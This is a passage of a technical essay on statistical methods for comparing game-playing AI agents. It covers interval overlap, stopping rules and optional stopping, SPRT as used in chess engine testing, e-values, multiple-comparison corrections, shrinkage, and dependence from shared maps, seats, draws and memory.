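Many readers compare two agents by their separate error bars and call the result undecided if the bars overlap. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) recommend this rule for ranking language models in *Don't Pass@k*, telling evaluators not to "declare a winner when intervals overlap". They value it as a simple way to stop people from reading too much into tiny gaps.

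Requiring two 95 percent intervals not to overlap is much stricter than testing the difference at the 5 percent level. Suppose both win rates have the same standard error s. The intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the win rates exceeds 1.96s + 1.96s = 3.92s. But squared standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, and a gap of 1.96 × √2 × s = 2.77s is already significant at the 5 percent level. Requiring a gap of 3.92s amounts to a two-sided test with a threshold of about 0.006.

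In the Da Vinci Code results, GPT-4o won 17 of 100 games against the baseline and Gemini 2.5 Flash won 19 of 61, which Zhang and colleagues report as 17.0 ± 7.4 and 31.1 ± 11.6 percent. The intervals overlap between 19.5 and 24.4 percent, so there would be no winner under the overlap rule. However, the normal-approximation interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 27.9 percentage points in Gemini's favour, and with uniform priors the probability that Gemini is the better player is about 0.98. The evidence for Gemini is marginal, but considerably stronger than the overlap suggests.

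Hariri and colleagues use a better method in the body of their paper than in the abstract. They divide the gap between two models by the standard error of the difference, and they treat the ranking as settled when the ratio reaches 1.645, which corresponds to 95 percent confidence in the order. In one simulation, two models had true success rates of 60.8 and 62.1 percent on a set of 30 questions, and the ratio reached 1.645 after about 199 runs through the questions. The abstract's rule requires the two 95 percent intervals to separate, which takes a ratio of 2.77. Since the ratio grows with the square root of the number of runs, that would take about 565 runs, nearly three times as many.

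Intervals that do not overlap are good evidence of a difference, so checking for overlap errs mainly by missing real differences. Using narrower intervals, of about 83 percent, would bring the check close to a 5 percent test when the two standard errors are equal. It would still fail for agents that played the same seeds, because separate intervals don't show how correlated the agents' results are. Arawjo writes that reading overlapping error bars by eye "does not answer the question" of which agent is best, and evalstats instead reports an interval for each pairwise difference.

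## Stopping rules and picking the best of many agents

The p-values and intervals so far rest on the assumption that the developer fixed the number of games in advance and tested only one agent. But developers often stop when the score looks clear, or test ten variants and report the best one.

### One score under two plans

Suppose two developers watch an agent win 20 games and lose 10. The first had planned to play 30 games, so the one-sided p-value against a win rate of 0.5 is 0.049. The second had planned to stop at the agent's tenth loss, which came in game 30. Under this plan, a result at least as extreme is 20 or more wins before the tenth loss, which happens exactly when the agent wins at least 20 of the first 29 games. At a win rate of 0.5, the probability of that is 16,489,546 / 2²⁹, so the second developer's p-value is 0.031.

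The plan for when to stop collecting data can determine whether a result is statistically significant. In *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, Fletcher (2023) gives the example of a biologist who catches 12 fruit flies, 9 with white eyes and 3 with red. If the biologist planned to catch 12 flies, the p-value against equal numbers in the population is about 0.07. If the plan was to stop at the third red-eyed fly, the p-value is about 0.03.

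The posterior is the same under both plans. If the number of games is fixed at 30, the probability of the score is 30,045,015 × θ²⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰. If play stops at the tenth loss, the last game has to be a loss, which leaves a third as many possible sequences, and the probability is 10,015,005 × θ²⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰. The constant cancels when Bayes' rule normalizes the posterior. With a uniform prior, both developers get a probability of superiority of 0.965 and a Bayes factor of 1.15 in favor of a difference.

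### The likelihood principle

The likelihood principle holds that the likelihood function contains all the information the data provide about θ, and that two results with proportional likelihoods are equivalent evidence. It implies that a stopping rule makes no difference to the evidence. In a 1963 passage that Fletcher quotes, the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman and the statistician Leonard Savage wrote that researchers don't need a plan for stopping and may quit because they are tired, the phone rings or the money runs out.

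The principle is appealing here because the two developers saw the same 30 games, and one developer's plan to stop at the tenth loss does not make the agent stronger. To compute a p-value from a log of the match, a reader would have to find out whether the developer would have kept playing if game 30 had been a win.

A stopping rule does matter if it carries information about the agent that the recorded games don't. For example, if a developer ends the match early because they privately saw the agent lose a dozen other games, those games influence the result. Fletcher excludes such cases from the principle.

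*Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains why the Bayes factor does not depend on the stopping rule, even when the rule favours impressive scores. Such a rule makes some results much more likely, but it multiplies their probability by the same factor under both hypotheses, so the ratio of the two probabilities stays the same. For a frequentist, according to the paper, leaving the stopping rule out of the calculation "is really no better than making up data".

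### Repeated looks and false alarms

The frequentist objection is that a developer who keeps checking has many chances to be lucky. The exact false-alarm rates for matches of up to 30 games between equal players are:

| When the developer announces that the agent is better | Share of matches with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| One-sided p-value of 0.05 or less after game 30 | 4.9% |
| The same p-value after game 10, 20 or 30 | 6.1% |
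| The same p-value after any game | 12.9% |
| Flat-prior probability of superiority of 0.95 or more after any game | 19.4% |

In the third row, five straight wins at the start are enough, which happens 3.1 percent of the time when the players are equal. The false positive rate keeps growing with the number of looks. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated two-group studies with no real effect and 100 looks at the data. An unadjusted threshold of 0.05 produced a false positive in 37.6 percent of them.

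Developers often do the same thing by adding games to a disappointing match. Suppose a 30-game match ends 19–11, with a one-sided p-value of 0.10, and the developer adds up to three batches of ten games, checking after each. If the players are equal, the chance that the p-value reaches 0.05 at one of these checks is 29 percent. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, point out that adding trials after an inconclusive fixed-size test invalidates its guarantee. This is awkward in their field, robotics, where a person may have to reset the scene after each of the 10 to 60 trials.

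Checking the results early does no harm if the developer plans the checks and raises the thresholds to compensate. A developer could announce an improvement at 9 wins in 10 games, 15 in 20 or 21 in 30, and equal players would trigger a false alarm only 3.8 percent of the time. Statisticians call this a group-sequential design. The drawback is that 20 wins in 30 would no longer count as an improvement.

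### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

The last row of the table seems to count against the claim that Bayesians can ignore stopping rules. Four straight wins already give a flat-prior probability of superiority of 0.969. If two equal agents kept playing forever, this probability is certain to pass 0.95 at some point, though it might take a very long time, because the lead, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed limit. A patient developer could therefore stop at that point and report a probability above 0.95 that an agent is better than its equal.

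Playing until the result looks favorable can't guarantee a large Bayes factor against exact equality. If the players are equal, the probability that this Bayes factor ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long they play and however often anyone checks.

The proof treats the Bayes factor as the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each game at even odds. With a uniform prior, the predicted probability of a second win after a first one is 2/3. A win in the second game then multiplies the Bayes factor by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, and a loss multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. Between equal players, a win and a loss are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the gambler expects neither gain nor loss. The same holds at every later game. If the gambler stops on reaching 20 dollars, the expected amount is still no more than one dollar, so the probability of ever reaching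 20 dollars is at most 1/20. This result is called Ville's inequality.

The two results differ because the foregone conclusion arises when the players are exactly equal, and a flat prior gives exact equality a probability of zero. An observer who thinks the players might be equal should give equality a positive prior probability. If that probability is one half, a Bayes factor of 20 in favor of a difference corresponds to a posterior probability of 0.952 for a difference. When the players are in fact equal, the posterior reaches that level in at most 5 percent of matches.

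Such replies don't satisfy Fletcher, who argues that some experiments are very likely to support a false hypothesis strongly, and that the likelihood principle treats their results as equal to those of far more reliable experiments. Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore hold that an experiment's reliability has no bearing on how well its result supports a hypothesis. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* defends that position and argues that the decision to stop should play no part in how we rationally update beliefs. *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference* concedes that the opposite intuition attracts even people with Bayesian sympathies, and offers three explanations of why it might still be mistaken.

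### Calibration and its limits

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder answered the objection in 2014 with a simulation that checked whether posterior odds are calibrated when the stopping point depends on the data. De Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, explain calibration using weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days with a forecast of 30 percent, and likewise for every other percentage.

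Half of the 40,000 simulated experiments had a true effect of exactly zero, and the other half had effects drawn from the prior. Each experiment ran until the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or it had 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with the same odds, the numbers from the two halves were very nearly in the ratio given by those odds, just as they were with a fixed sample size. This is also a theorem, and it holds for any stopping rule that depends only on the data.

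The theorem requires that the true effects follow the prior. De Heide and Grünwald repeated the simulation with a fixed effect instead of random draws from the prior, because real experiments have one true value and default priors seldom describe anyone's expectations about it. Calibration was then slightly off with fixed sample sizes and badly off with optional stopping, where the stated odds were on average much too high.

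The effect appears in the earlier pool of 1,000 variants, half of them equal to the baseline and half with a win rate of 60 percent. The developer uses a flat prior and accepts a variant when its probability of superiority reaches 0.95. If the developer checks only once, after 30 games, a variant again needs 20 wins, and 14 percent of the accepted variants are no better than the baseline. If the developer checks after every game and stops as soon as a variant reaches the threshold, 97 equal variants and 254 improved ones pass, instead of 25 and 146. The equal variants then make up 28 percent of those accepted. Stopping early finds far more of the improvements and uses fewer games, but it makes the stated probabilities less accurate.

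The error comes from the prior. A developer who knew the make-up of this pool would give a variant with four straight wins a probability of only 0.67 of being improved, instead of 0.969, and would keep playing. If that developer accepted variants only when the probability reached 0.95, at most 5 percent of the accepted variants would be equal to the baseline, however often the developer looked. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1984), in *Sensitivity of Bayes Inference with Data-Dependent Stopping Rules*, made the general point that a wrong prior does more damage when the data determine the stopping time.

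Some priors also depend on the stopping rule. Harold Jeffreys's formula derives a default prior from the design of an experiment. It gives Beta(½, ½) for a fixed number of games and Beta(½, 0) for play until the tenth loss. After 20 wins and 10 losses, the probability of superiority is 0.967 with the first prior and about 0.974 with the second, so a Bayesian who uses Jeffreys's formula violates the likelihood principle too.

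In an earlier version of their paper, *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017), de Heide and Grünwald tested whether anyone believes such a prior. Under Beta(½, ½), a coin's probability of heads is ten times as likely to lie within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as between 0.49 and 0.51. Someone who believed this should accept a bet that pays 11 cents in the first case and costs a dollar in the second. All the Bayesians they asked were willing to use the prior for testing, but most declined the bet.

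The Bayesian claim is therefore correct for someone whose prior honestly describes what to expect. A reader who doubts the developer's prior has reason to ask what the stopping rule was.

### Wald's sequential test and chess engines

Some methods let a developer look after every game and still limit the error rates. The oldest is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The developer names two win rates, say 0.5 and 0.6, and an acceptable error rate for each kind of mistake, α for wrongly choosing 0.6 and β for wrongly choosing 0.5. After each game, the developer updates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

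LLR = wins × ln(0.6/0.5) + losses × ln(0.4/0.5)

Each win adds 0.182 to the log-likelihood ratio, and each loss subtracts 0.223. Play ends in favour of a win rate of 0.6 when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and in favour of 0.5 when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). With the error rates α and β both at 5 percent, these bounds are 2.94 and −2.94.

After 20 wins and 10 losses the total is 1.41, less than halfway to the upper bound, so play continues. Nine more wins in a row would make the agent pass, and 20 losses in a row would make it fail. The upper bound corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. A Bayesian who initially considered 0.5 and 0.6 equally probable would be 95 percent sure of 0.6 at that point, and would stop at the same time as the frequentist.

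By Wald's approximations, the sequential test takes about 130 games on average if the true win rate is 0.5 or 0.6. A one-sided test with a fixed number of games and the same two error rates needs about 265. If the true win rate is 0.55, the sequential test takes about 210 games on average, and some matches run much longer.

Chess programmers routinely use the SPRT. They state the two hypotheses in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. An advantage of 5 points means an expected score of 50.7 percent, and an advantage of about 70 points means 60 percent. A guide for engine developers, *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, suggests testing 0 against 5 points for a change that should make a strong engine better, and −5 against 0 for a change that only tidies the code. In its sample test, the new version passed after 4,186 games, with 1,197 wins, 1,030 losses and 1,959 draws.

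Draws complicate the formula, because the likelihood then also depends on how often the engines draw. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, the engine's testing system handles this by replacing unknown quantities such as the draw rate with their best-fitting values. The resulting test behaves like Wald's when the permitted error rates are very small. (The system also scores games in pairs.)

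In *interpreting cutechess-cli SPRT + LOS output*, Swafford (2020) described a match in which the SPRT seemed to contradict the likelihood of superiority (LOS). After 18,379 games, a new version had 5,807 wins, 5,491 losses and 7,081 draws. The LOS was 99.9 percent, but the match program's SPRT accepted the null hypothesis, which Swafford took to mean that the new version was not even 1 Elo point better.

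Swafford had reversed the settings, entering 5 first and 1 second, because the program's help text described the first Elo value as the alternative hypothesis. Another contributor, Ajedrecista, checked the source code and found that the first value is the null hypothesis. The test result therefore favored an advantage of 5 points over an advantage of 1, which agrees with the estimate of 6 points from the score.

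Ajedrecista also warned against taking the LOS at face value after a sequential test, because the match tends to stop when the score is extreme. In one Stockfish test that a new version failed, the ordinary formula gave a LOS of about 0.5 percent, and the formula that allows for the stopping rule gave about 0.9 percent. The correction is small after 12,000 games, but a developer who uses the LOS itself to decide when to stop faces the error rate in the last row of the false-alarm table. In *Likelihood Of Success (LOS) in the real world*, Michel wrote that reading the LOS as a probability in sequential tests "leads to disastrous results".

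Wald's test compares an agent's win rate with a fixed value, so it suits the head-to-head design. Snyder and colleagues developed a sequential test for the two-arm design, with two robot controllers that each attempt the same task. The evaluator sets the maximum false-alarm rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. A computer then works out which pairs of success counts should stop the test, so that the false-alarm rate stays within the limit whatever the two true success rates are. If the test reaches the maximum number of trials without stopping, it gives no verdict. It needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a later method that also uses partial progress, because a win-or-loss score counts a robot that completes 90 percent of a task as a failure, the same as one that never moves.

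### E-values

Unlike the SPRT, an e-value doesn't need a specific alternative such as 0.6. It is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. The gambler's money in the proof of Ville's inequality is an e-value after every game. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) builds a theory of testing and estimation on this betting picture. Its methods stay valid whatever the researcher's reason for stopping.

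A developer who rejects equality when the e-value reaches 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent. With the uniform mixture, the e-value equals the Bayes factor, which is 1.15 after 20 wins in 30 games. It is 17 after 23 wins and 58 after 24, so the agent needs 24 wins to reach the threshold. A developer interested only in improvements can spread the bets over win rates from 0.5 to 1, and the agent then needs only 23.

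This protection makes a small advantage harder to detect. A developer who commits to 30 games and a one-sided test needs only 20 wins rather than 23, and an agent slightly stronger than its baseline will not reach 23 in most matches of this length. The protection also widens the intervals. The uniform mixture gives a 95 percent confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true win rate in at least 95 percent of matches. After 20 wins and 10 losses, its interval runs from 0.39 to 0.88, while Wilson's runs from 0.49 to 0.81.

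In return, e-values don't require anyone to know or trust the developer's plan for when to stop. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks at the data, an e-value method gave false positives in 2.2 percent of studies, compared with 37.6 percent for the ordinary p-value.

*Safe Testing* (2019) distinguishes stopping within a match from deciding to add another. E-values allow both, because the e-values of successive matches can be multiplied even if the first result was the reason for playing the second. Two separate 20–10 matches give 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.3. A gambler who keeps betting on the basis of all the games so far does better, because he begins the second match expecting the agent to win, and the same 40 wins and 20 losses then give 4.5.

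### The best of ten agents

Testing many agents raises the chance of a false positive, just as checking the results many times does. If a developer tests ten variants over 30 games each, and all ten are exactly as strong as the baseline, the probability that at least one wins 20 or more games is 1 − (1 − 0.0494)¹⁰, or 40 percent. The best of the ten wins 19.2 games on average, so a best score of 20–10 is unremarkable.

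Two corrections are in common use. Sture Holm's method controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of making any false announcement. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false announcements among all those made.

Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method both begin by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten tests at the 5 percent level, Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits also start at 0.05/10 but rise faster, to 2 × 0.05/10, then 3 × 0.05/10, and so on. The developer finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and accepts that agent and every agent with a smaller one.

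In an invented example, ten agents win 24, 22, 21, 20, 18, 16, 15, 14, 13 and 12 of 30 games. The top five are:

| Wins | Observed share | One-sided p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 0.0007 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 71% |
| 22 | 73% | 0.0081 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 67% |
| 21 | 70% | 0.0214 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 65% |
| 20 | 67% | 0.0494 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 63% |
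| 18 | 60% | 0.181 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 59% |

Four agents pass without a correction, two pass with Benjamini–Hochberg, and one passes with Holm. Holm suits a developer who will publish a single claim that an agent is better and would be embarrassed if it were wrong. For choosing candidates for a longer test, Benjamini–Hochberg is more suitable, because occasionally including an agent that is no better only means playing some extra games.

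Neither correction helps if the developer reports only the winner and not how many agents were tested. A fresh match avoids the problem because the new games were not used to choose the best agent. If that agent is no better than the baseline, its chance of winning at least 20 of 30 new games is again 4.9 percent.

### Shrinking the agents towards their mean

With a separate flat prior for each agent, a 20–10 score gives a 0.965 probability of superiority whether the agent was tested alone or picked as the best of a hundred. As with stopping rules, this probability is correct if the prior is correct. But the other agents' results are evidence about what a typical agent is like, and separate flat priors don't use it.

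The usual Bayesian remedy is to assume that the agents' win rates come from a common distribution and estimate that distribution from the results. In the example, the ten agents won 17.5 games on average. If they all had the same win rate, luck alone would give their win counts a variance of about 7.3. The actual variance is 16.9, so the agents seem to differ in strength, but luck accounts for a good part of the spread.

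A Beta distribution that matches this mean and variance is equivalent to about 21 earlier games, with 12.25 wins and 8.75 losses. Adding these to each agent's record gives the last column of the table. For the best agent, the estimate is (24 + 12.25)/(30 + 21), or 71 percent instead of 80. Estimates for agents near the mean hardly change, and those for the weakest agents rise. The estimate for the agent with 12 wins, for example, goes from 40 percent to about 47.5.

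An agent's estimated win rate depends on the other agents' results as well as its own. The agent with 20 wins has an estimated win rate of 63 percent here. Its probability of superiority is 0.97, slightly higher than before, because the other agents' results suggest that agents of this kind tend to beat the baseline. Suppose instead that the ten agents had won 20, 18, 17, 16, 16, 15, 14, 14, 13 and 12 games. The variance of these counts is 5.8, less than the 7.5 that luck alone would produce. The method then finds no real differences and gives all ten agents the same estimate, 51.7 percent, including the one that won 20–10.

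That is too drastic, since ten matches can't establish that the agents are identical. A fuller analysis puts a prior on the spread as well and shrinks the estimates a little less. Shrinkage also assumes that only the results distinguish the agents. If nine agents use rewordings of one prompt and the tenth runs on a different language model, there is little reason to shrink the tenth's estimate towards the others.

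Unlike the two corrections, shrinkage gives an estimate for every agent and needs no threshold. It also doesn't become stricter just because the developer tested more agents. Adding a hundred variants with the same mean and spread would leave the estimates almost unchanged, but it would lower Holm's first limit from 0.005 to less than 0.0005. However, shrinkage doesn't guarantee anything about false alarms if the assumed distribution is wrong.

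### The 697 tests in GVGAI-LLM

In a 2026 revision of GVGAI-LLM, their benchmark of arcade-style games, Li and colleagues compared nine language models on 30 game levels, with five games per model on each level. Six of the models also played with a longer prompt that included recent moves. They ran 697 two-sided Fisher tests, each comparing two models on the same level with the same prompt. None was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

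The design made any other outcome nearly impossible. With five games on each side, the most extreme result is that one side wins all five and the other wins none, which has a p-value of 2/252, or 0.0079. The Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the k-th smallest p-value is k × 0.05/697, which first reaches 0.0079 at k = 111. So at least 111 pairs would have needed this result before the method could call any of them significant. The next possible p-value is 0.048, and results at that level would count only if at least 664 of the 697 tests were that lopsided or more so. With nine games on each side, a single pair with nine wins against none would have been enough.

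Li and colleagues correctly describe this result as a lack of power. They are less careful with a second set of 55 tests, which compared the two prompts for the same model on the same level. None of these was significant either, and the team suggests that spatial reasoning, not a lack of memory, therefore holds the models back. But for any of these tests to be significant, at least nine would have had to show a complete reversal, from five wins to none or the other way round, so the tests provide almost no evidence about memory.

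The same data give very strong evidence once the levels of a game are combined, so the correction isn't the main obstacle. In the game Escape, Gemini 3 Flash won 24 of 25 games and GPT-4o mini won 1 of 25. Fisher's test on those totals gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹, which would remain significant after a correction for 697 tests, or for many millions.

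## Games that are not independent repeats

Every calculation so far treats the games as independent, with one fixed win rate. Games on the same map tend to end the same way, so 30 of them provide less information than 30 independent games. The usual p-values and posterior probabilities are then too extreme. Swapping seats on each map has the opposite effect, so the usual formulas understate the evidence.

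### Deterministic players

In *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming*, Berzack and Katz (2025) built a Connect Four program with a language model's help and tested it against three programs available online. Their program and two of the opponents always play the same move in the same position, so a rematch against either of those two "simply repeated the same game". They therefore played ten games against only the third opponent, whose moves vary slightly, and their program won all ten.

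If the null hypothesis is that two players are equal, ten wins in ten independent games give a one-sided p-value of 0.001, but ten copies of the same won game count as only one win, which gives 0.5. When the opponent plays with only a little randomness, the right p-value is somewhere between these, and the number of distinct games in the logs gives a rough idea of where. Bjarnason and colleagues found that language-model agents' runs diverge even with the randomness set to zero, so these agents seldom repeat a whole game.

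### Shared maps and the effective number of games

Suppose the agent and the baseline played their 30 games on ten maps, three on each, and some maps suit the agent better than others. The intraclass correlation ρ (rho) is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between maps. It is 0 if the map makes no difference and 1 if the map fully determines who wins. With ρ = 0.3 and an average win rate of 50 percent, the win rate on a given map typically differs from the average by about 27 percentage points.

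If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, each result has variance σ² = θ(1 − θ), and two results on the same map have covariance ρσ². The number of wins in m games on one map combines m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Different maps are independent, so the variance over all n games is nσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The last factor is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing by it gives the number of independent games that would be equally informative:

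effective number of games = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For the match this is 30/1.6, or about 19. The score is then 1.44 standard errors above one half instead of 1.83, and the one-sided p-value from the bell curve rises from 0.034 to 0.074.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that putting the effective number into the binomial formula is only an approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws a separate win rate for each map from a Beta distribution. Under that model, an agent that is equal to its opponent on average wins 20 or more games 9.8 percent of the time, twice the 4.9 percent given by the exact binomial test.

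Playing more games on the same ten maps helps little, because the effective number of games cannot exceed 10/ρ, or 33. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a severe case in which language models rated each item ten times. On one benchmark ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

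The correction also needs an estimate of ρ, and ten maps with three games each give an imprecise one. An estimate of 0.3 would have a standard error of roughly 0.2. A developer who has thirty maps would do better to play one game on each.

### Swapping seats

Berzack and Katz's program always moved first, and the first player can force a win in Connect Four. In any game where moving first helps, always moving first inflates an agent's win rate. If the first player wins 60 percent of games between equally strong agents, the one that always moves first has a 29 percent chance of winning at least 20 of 30 games. Playing more games makes the false conclusion that this agent is stronger seem more certain.

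Giving each player the first move equally often removes this bias. Swapping seats on the same map or opening also removes some of the luck. Suppose the agent wins with probability θ + b when it moves first and θ − b when it moves second. The variance of its wins over the two games is 2θ(1 − θ) − 2b², which is 2b² below the binomial value. If the first player wins 80 percent of games between equal players, the variance drops from 0.50 to 0.32, and 30 games are as informative as 47 independent ones. The normal approximation then gives a 20–10 score a p-value of about 0.011.

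The total score doesn't show whether pairing has helped. Fifteen pairs could produce 20–10 in either of these ways:

| Pairs the agent swept | Pairs split 1–1 | Pairs the baseline swept | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 0.133 |

The p-values come from the binomial test on the swept pairs, because equal players are equally likely to sweep a pair. In the first row, the seat decided most games. In the second row, each player did well on certain maps from either seat.

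Stockfish's testing system also uses pairs of games. Because chess has draws, a pair can yield 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points, and the system estimates the variance from how often each total occurs. Its documentation reports a substantial saving over modelling single games as wins, draws or losses.

In the TalkChess thread *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, Michel (2018) explained that a lopsided opening gives the two games of a pair different odds without making them dependent, and that the different odds are enough to make the sum of their scores vary less. Michel (2019) later found that scoring Stockfish's games in pairs reduced the variance by about 15 percent, so the same precision takes about 15 percent fewer games. Kai Laskos found a 17 percent reduction in a separate match. When Laskos played Stockfish against an identical copy with a fixed amount of search per move, the pair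 scores had no variance.

*Question to math expert may be Ajedrecista* (2026) points out that the unit of scoring can change who is ahead. If engine A wins three pairs by 1½–½ and engine B wins two by 2–0, A leads by three pairs to two but has won three games to B's four. Counting points instead of pairs won avoids the problem.

### McNemar's test on shared seeds

When the agent and the baseline play the same random seeds, McNemar's test counts only the discordant pairs, which are the seeds that one won and the other lost. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with two methods and 20 problems. Both methods solve 7 problems and both fail on 4. The new method alone solves 8, and the old one alone solves 1. If the methods were equally good, each of the 9 discordant problems would be equally likely to favour either, so the two-sided p-value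 is 2 × (9 + 1)/2⁹, or 0.039. Fisher's test on the totals, 15 of 20 against 8 of 20, gives 0.054.

Pairing can raise the p-value as well as lower it. Fisher's test gives 0.37 for the AgenticSTS versions that won 6 and 3 of their 10 games. Suppose both had played the same ten seeds. If the version with skills won all three seeds that the other version won, plus three more, the discordant pairs (seeds that only one version won) split 3–0 and the two-sided p-value is 0.25. If the two versions won on entirely different seeds, the split is 6–3 and the p-value is 0.51.

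For this reason *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design scientific instruments, reports the discordant counts along with the p-values, so readers can see how few episodes a difference depends on. The counts can also show that a comparison has no realistic chance of separating two models. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), two language models disagreed on 241 questions of one benchmark, and one model led by one question.

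Applying the design effect to such a comparison can be a mistake. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four language models answered each of 120 prompts five times. For estimating an overall rate, the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. But all four models answered the same prompts, so the effect of a hard prompt largely cancelled out of the differences between them. Sharing prompts therefore made the comparison more precise and should have narrowed its intervals, whereas a design-effect correction would have widened them.

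### Three players at one table

Placings in a multiplayer match also depend on each other, because only one player can finish first. In the Eurogame arena, Zhang and colleagues had each agent appear 12 times per game, four times in each of the three seats. The 480 matches produced 1,440 placings, which are not independent. To calculate their intervals, the researchers resampled whole matches 5,000 times for each game, keeping each match's three placings together.

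Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller study with matched scenarios, each with a fixed random setup and a fixed seat for the agent under test. One language model, Qwen3.8-Max, played Splendor through two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. It outranked 33.3 percent of its opponents with one harness and 91.7 percent with the other, and the second was better in all six scenarios. Resampling the scenarios gave an interval of 50 to 75 percentage points for the gain. This interval is weaker evidence than it looks, because when all six differences are positive, every resample must also show a gain. A two-sided sign test, a binomial test on the six directions, gives a p-value of 0.031, or 0.125 after correction for four comparisons. Zhang and colleagues treat the result as a reason to repeat the experiment.

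### Draws

Suppose a 30-game match ends with 12 wins, 4 losses and 14 draws. There are three common ways to analyse it:

| Treatment of draws | Agent's share | One-sided p-value | Probability of superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them (12–4) | 75% | 0.038 | 0.975 |
| Count half a win each, then use the binomial test (19–11) | 63% | 0.100 | 0.925 |
| Model wins, draws and losses | 63% | 0.030 | 0.975 |

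Counting each draw as half a win and then applying the binomial formula makes the result look weaker than it is. The formula assumes that every game scores 0 or 1, so it overstates the variance when some games are draws, which score ½. Draws can still count as half a win in the estimate, provided the variance is calculated from all three outcomes or by resampling matches.

Dropping the draws gives a reasonable test of which player is stronger. With a uniform prior over the shares of wins, draws and losses, the probability of superiority is exactly the same whether or not the draws are included. However, 75 percent is the agent's share of decisive games only, and a reader who takes it for the expected score will overestimate the agent's advantage.

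When nearly every game is drawn, a match gives little information about either player. The testers of Stockfish therefore adopted openings that favour one side. Pohl, in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, expected these to cut the draw rate from about 90 to about 50 percent. If an opening is too lopsided, though, the same colour can win both games of a pair, which then ends 1–1 and doesn't separate the engines. TCEC, a championship for chess engines, chooses openings for two of its leagues to keep draws below 80 percent while limiting such pairs.

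### Drift and memory

A win rate can change during a match. The provider may update the language model behind an agent, the opponent may learn, or the agent may keep notes from one game to the next. If these changes don't depend on the results, the binomial formula slightly overstates the variance, which makes its p-value conservative. But the average win rate can be misleading. If an agent wins 8 of its first 15 games and 12 of its last 15, its average of two thirds may not describe the agent at either the start or the end of the match.

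Memory that reacts to results causes the opposite error. An agent that discovers a good opening by luck and writes it down will win more of the later games, so one lucky game counts several times. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found a similar dependence between rounds of a repeated game. In 63 of 126 runs by language models, the next choice depended significantly, at the 5 percent level, on whether the previous round was a win, a loss or a tie. Chance alone would produce about six such runs.

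A developer can prevent the second problem by clearing the agent's memory before each game. If the developer wants to measure learning between games, the whole series of 30 games is one observation, and they need several series that each start with an empty memory.

Model updates are harder to control. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) compared seven language models at strategic games, and the providers have since withdrawn two of the models. Zhang and colleagues record each agent's model version and the scope of its memory, so readers at least know what played.

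### What a runs test can detect

Pechon-Elkins and Chun used a runs test to check their games for dependence. A run is an unbroken series of wins or losses. Too few runs suggest that results tend to repeat, and too many suggest that they alternate. The researchers tested the win–loss sequences of 28 pairings of models and found no p-value below 0.05, which they present as support for treating the games as independent.

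A short sequence of games gives only weak evidence that results are independent. If 20 wins and 10 losses come in random order, the expected number of runs (unbroken streaks of wins or losses) is 14.3, and a two-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects randomness only at 9 runs or fewer, or at 20 or more. Suppose successive results have a correlation of 0.3, so that the agent wins 77 percent of games after a win but 47 percent after a loss. The 30 games then carry about as much information about the win rate as 17 independent games, but the test detects the dependence in only 35 percent of 20–10 matches. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's pairings played even fewer games, 10 to 18 of each type.

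The test also uses only the order of the results. If a developer cycles through ten maps three times, games on the same map are ten games apart, and even a strong map effect may barely change the number of runs.

### Clustered and hierarchical analysis

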